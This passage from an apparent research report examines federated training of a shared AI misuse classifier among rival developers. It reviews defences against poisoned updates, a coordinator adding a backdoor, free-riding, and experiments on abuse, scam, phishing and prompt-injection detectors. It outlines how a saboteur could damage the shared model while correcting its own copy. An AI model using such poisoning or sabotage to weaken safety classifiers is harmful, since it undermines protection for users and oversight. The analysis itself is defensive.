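Standard rules did little against the attack on the chat model. With three malicious clients in ten, plain averaging had a safety score of 52, and seven existing defences scored between 52 and 62. With a different set of ordinary conversations, several of these defences did worse than plain averaging. Tao and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise malicious updates and gave suspicious clients less weight, which raised the score to between 84 and 92. Chu, Garcia-Recuero and colleagues report that robust aggregation protected a federated classifier for web pages on sensitive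 topics such as health and political beliefs, but their clients were individual users, who are easier to compare than five companies with different customers.

Secure aggregation interferes with these defences, because a coordinator that sees only the sum of the updates can't compute a median or inspect a suspicious update. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, which describes a protocol for hospitals, explicitly makes no claim to protect against poisoning. AI developers have other options because they know one another and can sign contracts. Each could keep the data and settings from every round, so an independent auditor could repeat the training and compare the result with what the developer sent. The coordinator could also test each new model on invented prompts for every category and return to the previous version if detection suddenly drops.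 These tests would catch broad damage but probably not a weakness limited to one unusual phrase.

The coordinator might also cheat. *When the Aggregator Cheats* points out that ordinary secure aggregation does not stop the server from changing the final model, for instance by adding a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave). In the hospital protocol, clients submit tags with their updates and use the tags to check the sum the server publishes. Five developers could do something similar, or have two parties calculate the sum independently.

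### Why a developer might contribute less than it could

A developer can also cheat by free-riding. It could send an update of nearly zero, or train on a few old conversations, and still receive the shared classifier. Secure aggregation makes this hard to detect.

Suppose contributing costs a developer 5, including labelling, computing, legal advice and the risk of leaks. Each contribution is worth 2 to each of the five developers, including the contributor. If all five contribute, each gains 5 × 2 − 5 = 5. A developer that holds back while the other four contribute gains 4 × 2 = 8, so it does better by holding back. If all five reason this way, nobody contributes and each gains 0.

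Competition makes cooperation less attractive. Suppose a developer's benefit is its own gain minus r times the average gain of its rivals. If all five developers contribute, each gains 5, so each one's benefit is 5 − 5r. At r = 0.2, the benefit is 4. At r = 1, the rivals' average gain hurts a developer as much as its own gain helps, so no developer benefits from joint training.

For misuse detection, r is probably well below 1, because few customers choose a chatbot for its fraud filter. It could be negative if a scandal at one company leads to stricter rules for all. But a classifier that blocks fewer honest users helps a rival win customers. Better detection at one developer can also drive attackers to another, as happened with the refused biology requests.

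A competitor might gain from making the shared classifier worse. If one of five equally weighted developers adds an error e to its update, the shared model shifts by e/5. That developer knows the error and can subtract e/5 from its own copy, while the other four use the damaged model. The correction becomes less exact over several rounds, because the others' later updates respond to the error, but the saboteur may still do little harm to its own copy.

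*Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* assumes a milder form of selfishness, in which organisations train honestly because they all want the best shared model, but may inflate their own contribution scores or lower those of others to get a larger reward. Direct competitors might not even train honestly. Rewards based on contribution also need a measure that nobody can manipulate, but secure aggregation hides the individual updates, which would be the obvious basis for one.

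Audits and conditional access are more practical. In the example, a developer gains 3 per round by holding back. If an audit has a 10% chance of detecting this, the penalty must exceed 30 to deter it. Six rounds of full cooperation are worth 30 to a developer, so the contract could exclude a developer caught holding back for more than six rounds, or require a deposit. It could also give the outputs for a category only to developers that supplied labelled examples of it, as with the catalogue head in the drug project. But this would exclude small developers that have no examples and may need the detector most.

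### Competition law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and section 1 of the US Sherman Act both prohibit anticompetitive agreements between companies. Neither forbids cooperation on safety, and both can allow joint projects whose benefits outweigh the harm to competition. A shared misuse classifier could well qualify, but no authority is known to have assessed one.

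The main risk is probably that developers could infer a rival's sales, customers or plans from reports of its participation, its number of conversations and the frequency of each category. Reporting only totals is safer, but with three developers, each can still subtract its own figure to get the sum for the other two. An independent coordinator could collect the figures and publish only what training requires.

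Developers should also avoid agreeing on which customers to refuse, since a joint refusal could look like a boycott. They would be safer agreeing only on what the labels mean, with each developer setting its own thresholds and deciding what to do about a flagged conversation. If the shared classifier became much better than anything a company could build alone, keeping out a smaller competitor without a good reason could also restrict competition.

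## What experiments on federated abuse detection have found

Researchers have jointly trained abuse detectors across social-media servers, mobile-service companies' data and simulated clients. In the study closest to AI developers' case, joint training helped participants that had few labelled examples, but the benefit disappeared when half the participants labelled posts by the opposite rule. No experiment used rival AI developers' logs.

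### Fifty social-media servers

Mastodon is a social network of independently run servers that exchange posts. Each server's administrator, often a volunteer, sets its moderation rules and controls only its own data. AI developers are in a similar position, although they are far larger and compete for customers.

*Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (Zia, Castro and colleagues, 2025) tests FedMod, a system in which servers jointly train classifiers to detect harmful posts, posts by bots and posts that need a content warning. The researchers collected 219,577 public posts from 50 servers between March and June 2023 for the test.

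Each server had only 128 labelled posts per task, few enough for a volunteer to manage. It fine-tuned a multilingual version of BERT on these posts in eight steps of 16. After each step, the server fetched the models of two other servers and averaged them with its own. FedMod has no coordinator and produces no single shared model, because each server picks its own partners. Zia and colleagues compared choosing partners at random with choosing those whose trending hashtags were most similar to the server's own.

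The table gives macro-F1, averaged over the servers. The third column is the approximate score of a classifier that never flags anything.

| Task | Share of posts | Never flagging | Each server alone | Random partners | Similar partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 7.5% | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Bot posts | 19.4% | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Content warnings | 5.0% | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

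Joint training improved all three classifiers, but they remained weak. The harmful-post classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.71. If its F1 on harmless posts was 0.96, its F1 on harmful ones was only 0.46, which is too low for a developer to use it to block conversations automatically. Some servers did very badly when they trained alone. One server's own model for harmful posts had a macro-F1 of 0.36, which is worse than never flagging anything.

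Much of the gain probably occurred because labels were scarce. A typical server's 128 posts included only about ten harmful ones. Raising the number of partners from two to ten improved the harmful-post score by 20% when each server had 16 labelled posts, but by only 4% when it had 128. A large AI developer has far more labelled conversations, so it should gain less on common categories such as phishing. For a category in which it has confirmed only ten cases, it may be in much the same position as the servers.

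Similar partners worked better than random ones, perhaps because they shared more relevant language. However, each server tested its model on its own posts from the same period, which favours partners with similar traffic. This test could not show whether a dissimilar partner would be more useful when a new kind of abuse arrives from elsewhere.

### Mistakes, strictness and opposite rules

Zia and colleagues had no labels from the administrators, so they labelled posts with Google's Perspective API. A post counted as harmful if it scored above 0.5 on any of six attributes, such as insult or threat. All 50 servers therefore shared one external definition of harm, and the main experiment did not test the servers' own definitions. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces the share of harmful posts from 7.48% to 2.71%, a drop of almost two-thirds.

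To imitate careless administrators, the researchers flipped 25% of the training labels at random. Because most posts are harmless, about four in five of the posts labelled harmful after the flip were actually harmless. The score of the servers' own models fell by 12.69%, from 0.63 to 0.55. With FedMod the score was about 0.63, so averaging with two partners roughly offset the drop. Random mistakes differ from server to server and partly cancel in the average.

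Differences in strictness did little harm. Zia and colleagues let half of the servers use a cut-off of 0.8 and measured the effect on the other half, which kept the stricter 0.5. The stricter half's average score fell by 2.73%, a change small enough to be due to chance, although 68% of these servers had at least one more tolerant partner. The researchers attribute this to both groups still moderating much the same type of content. It may also have helped that the two cut-offs label fewer than 5% of all posts differently. The reported scores do not cover the tolerant servers, whose models might have started to flag posts that those servers allow.

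Opposite rules did much more damage. When a quarter of the servers labelled harmful posts harmless and harmless posts harmful, the other servers' average performance fell by 8.2%, though it was still 4.7% better than if they had trained alone. When half of the servers did this, the rest did worse than if they had trained alone. No administrator would adopt such a policy, and Zia and colleagues call the test purposefully unrealistic. AI developers are more likely to disagree completely on only a few kinds of conversation, such as requests for exploit code, and this disagreement would barely change an average over all posts.

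The content-warning task comes closer to real differences of opinion, because users decided for themselves whether to add a warning to their posts. Servers training alone barely did better than never flagging anything. FedMod raised the score to 0.58, so joint training still helped when labels were inconsistent. But 3,905 people added these warnings, and their opinions presumably varied within each server as well as between servers, whereas two companies would each apply a consistent policy.

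In FedMod, Zia and colleagues did not train a model on all the servers' posts together, so it is unknown how much keeping the data apart reduces performance. They tested the system by replaying collected posts with every server taking part, and had not yet deployed it among administrators.

### Random absence among hundreds of servers

*DeTox-Fed* (Leonidou, Salamanos and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment on the same family of social networks, did vary server participation. It trained a classifier for toxic conversations on data from Pleroma, another network of independent servers. The classifier uses the shape of a conversation, the activity of its participants and the sentiment of the replies, and relies little on the wording of posts. It also links conversations that share participants.

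In the main participation test, 287 servers each had 200 labelled conversations, and the coordinator drew a random group of servers for each of 300 rounds. Macro-F1 was 69.5% with ten servers per round, 69.6% with 25 and 69.5% with 50. A server trained about ten times in the whole run with ten per round, and about 52 times with 50. This agrees well with the theory that random absence hardly affects the final result of a long run.

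The result is only moderately reassuring for AI developers, because each of the 287 servers was equally likely to take part and many others could replace an absent one. The researchers did not run such a test on their Mastodon data, where only five servers had enough labelled conversations and all five took part in every round.

Leonidou and colleagues also varied the toxicity cut-off above which a post counted as toxic, changing it on all servers together. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 lowered macro-F1 only from 69.5% to 67.8%, but precision on toxic conversations fell from 72% to 59%. Some of this drop is expected because toxic examples are rarer at the higher cut-off. A coordinator that monitored only macro-F1 would have missed most of the change.

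The study does not compare joint training with servers that train alone or with pooled data, so it does not establish whether joint training helped. Its results do show the risk of testing a classifier against labels that come from a model. The researchers trained an existing text classifier, GraphNLI, on toxicity scores from a program called Detoxify. On Pleroma, GraphNLI scored 90% against labels derived from Detoxify and 65% against the judgements of GPT-5.6 Sol. The first score mostly measures how well GraphNLI imitates Detoxify. FedMod's results on harmful posts have the same weakness, because Perspective supplied both the training labels and the test labels.

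The researchers also tried general-purpose language models instead of joint training. Each server gave the model 20 of its own labelled conversations as examples and shared nothing with other servers. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74% on Pleroma and 80% on Mastodon, compared with about 70% and 75% for the federated classifier, though on different test sets. The language models cost between $1.09 and $8.82 per 1,000 conversations, while the federated classifier cost $0.13 including training. For ten million conversations a day, the language models would cost roughly $11,000 to $88,000. An AI developer can run its own model for less than that, so it should check how well that model does with a few examples before joining a federation.

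### Nine companies that protect mobile apps

An earlier study, *FedCRI* (Fereidooni, Dmitrienko and colleagues, 2022), used data from companies rather than volunteers. It used six years of records from nine European providers of financial, payment and insurance apps. The providers had 23.8 million users in total, ranging from about 4,000 at the smallest to 12.6 million at the largest.

Each app reported warning signs from the user's phone, for example that someone had removed the phone's built-in restrictions, altered the app's code or installed a suspicious app. A small neural network then classified each report as high risk, medium risk, low risk or a false alarm. Training the shared model took 100 rounds, with one pass over each provider's data per round.

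On each provider's own data, the shared model's accuracy was within one percentage point of that of the provider's own model. Its advantage was on other providers' data. The largest provider's own model recognised 99.7% of the high-risk reports in its own records but only 40.5% of those in another provider's. The shared model recognised at least 97% of the reports in every category at all nine providers.

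For a misuse classifier, this suggests that a developer with plenty of data might see no improvement on its current traffic. It would benefit when attacks that another developer had already seen appeared among its own users, as happened when a platform diverted biology requests to a competitor of Anthropic. An evaluation that uses only each developer's past logs would therefore underestimate the value of joint training.

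The shared model depended heavily on who took part. Fereidooni and colleagues left out two of the larger providers, one at a time, and tested the model on the missing provider's data. It did poorly, although still better than guessing among the four categories. The results do not show whether the model also did worse on data from the eight remaining providers, which is what a group of developers would most want to know after one leaves.

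The researchers also trained the model on reports from older phone systems and tested it on newer ones. It mostly worked, but failed at one provider where 4,654 of 4,818 test reports were false alarms, many of a kind absent from the training data. They recommend retraining monthly or after each release of a phone operating system. A misuse classifier would probably need retraining at least as often, because attackers can change their wording within a day.

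The near-perfect scores are unlikely to carry over to misuse detection. Four security experts labelled single warning signs and combinations of them, and the model took those same signs as input, so it could learn much of the task by memorising the label for each combination. This would also explain why it did so badly on unfamiliar combinations. People who misuse a chatbot write free text, for which there is no list of labelled combinations. The same experts also labelled all nine providers' data, so the providers could not disagree about definitions.

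Fereidooni and colleagues ran all the training on one laptop. The data came from real companies, but unlike the drug companies in MELLODDY, these companies did not train together over a network.

### Prompt injection, scams and phishing

The experiments closest in subject to AI misuse are also the smallest or most artificial. In *Privacy-Preserving Prompt Injection Detection for LLMs Using Federated Learning*, Jayathilaka (2025) built a detector for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into a model's input to change its behaviour. A frozen encoder turned each of the dataset's 509 prompts into numbers, and three simulated clients trained a logistic regression on those numbers for ten rounds.

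One client had about 90% harmless prompts, and according to the results section, the other two had about 90% malicious ones. Despite this strong label shift, the federated detector classified all 102 test prompts correctly, as did a detector trained on the pooled prompts. The test was too easy to reveal a small loss from federation, and even after 102 correct answers, the true error rate could be almost 3%. Jayathilaka acknowledges that the perfect scores reflect a small and controlled dataset. The study also has no comparison with clients that train alone, and all three clients share a single set of labels.

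*AI-in-the-Loop* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects scams during a conversation and, with the user's consent, replies in the user's place to waste the scammer's time. The researchers simulated ten clients over 30 rounds, mostly using dialogues written by language models. Some clients had only scams and others only legitimate conversations.

Hossain and colleagues' paper on scam detection provides no evidence on whether federated training improves detection, because its federated experiment measured the quality of replies to scammers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the replies scored 0.80 for keeping the scammer engaged after five rounds of training and 0.81 after 30. Their relevance rose from 0.74 to 0.75. The clients began with a version of the guard model MD-Judge that the researchers had already fine-tuned, so there may have been little left to learn. The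 researchers tested detection separately, without federated training. In that test, MD-Judge had an F1 between 0.83 and 0.97 on four datasets, and on three of them it flagged 20% to 32% of the legitimate conversations.

Mozilla.ai's *Federate Phishing Detection* compares federated and pooled training of a small network that recognises phishing links from the characters in a web address. The federated model, trained across ten simulated clients, reached 95.2% accuracy and the pooled model 98.4%, so the federated model made three times as many errors. Each client had a random share of the same data, so differences between the clients' data don't explain the gap. A good part of it is probably due to shorter training, since the federated model had only three rounds of one pass each and the pooled model had 20 passes.

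### Federated guard models

Researchers have recently begun to apply federated training to guards for AI systems. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) presents FGLGuard, which looks for attacks in systems where several AI agents work together. When one guard was trained across four collections of agent behaviour, its AUC on each collection was within 0.03 of the AUC from pooled training.

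This is the best evidence so far that federation only slightly reduces the accuracy of a guard on AI systems, but it is uneven. On attacks that come through an agent's tools, the federated and pooled guards both had an AUC of 0.998. On AgentDojo, a test of agents under attack, the federated guard had 0.589 and the pooled one 0.619. Guessing would give 0.5, and two detectors that barely work will have similar scores however they are trained. The paper also tested language models as judges on ordinary traffic, and they blocked 17% to 54% of it, so a small trained guard may be worthwhile even for a developer that already has a strong general model.

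*SafeLM* (2026) reports 98.0% accuracy in detecting harm with a federated system that also includes encryption and protection against malicious updates. Accuracy dropped most, by 3.8 percentage points, when the researchers removed a step that creates artificial examples of the rarer classes. The same step could help detect rare categories of misuse, but overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a classifier detects them.

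### How the experiments compare

The table covers the studies with the clearest federated designs. "Real" means the data is divided by actual organisation, even where the researchers simulated the training.

| Study | Clients | Source of labels | Attendance | Compared with training alone | Compared with pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zia and colleagues | 50 Mastodon servers, real | Perspective API, post authors, account owners | All | Macro-F1 higher by 0.04 to 0.08 | Not tested |
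| Leonidou and colleagues | 287 Pleroma servers or 5 Mastodon servers, real | Detoxify or GPT-5.6 Sol | Random groups on Pleroma, all on Mastodon | Not tested | Not tested |
| Fereidooni and colleagues | 9 companies, real | One team of experts | All, or all but one | About equal on own data, far better on others' | Not tested |
| Jayathilaka | 3, simulated | One hand-labelled dataset | All | Not tested | Equal, both 100% |
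| Hossain and colleagues | 10, simulated | Makers of the datasets | All | Not tested for detection | Not tested for detection |
| *Federate Phishing Detection* | 10, simulated | One dataset | Some clients each round | Not tested | 3.2 points less accurate |

No study in the table compares federated training with both training alone and training on pooled data. The two that found a gain over training alone used data from real organisations but had no pooled model. The two with a pooled model split a single dataset among clients and did not test models that each client trained alone. These results therefore cannot show what share of the benefit of pooling a federated misuse classifier would keep.

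### Conditions that remain untested

All clients in these experiments used the same categories, so mismatched label sets remain untested. Zia and colleagues' mixed cut-offs come closest to a difference in policy, but they came from two settings of one external classifier.

The participants did not set decision thresholds according to how serious each type of error was for them. The researchers did not count how many individual decisions changed between model versions.

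Absence was random in DeTox-Fed and permanent in FedCRI, and Stricker and colleagues chose which rounds the absent participant missed. No participant in these experiments was absent because of what its data contained, as a developer might be during a fraud investigation.

Researchers could test the effects of partial participation and differing labels without any AI developer's logs. They could take five of the larger Mastodon servers, have each administrator label posts by the server's own rules, and withdraw one server from training in the weeks when it has the most harmful posts. They could then count how many of the shared classifier's decisions change on the other four. The experiment would not include attackers who move to another provider after being blocked, or participants who might gain from making a competitor's classifier worse.
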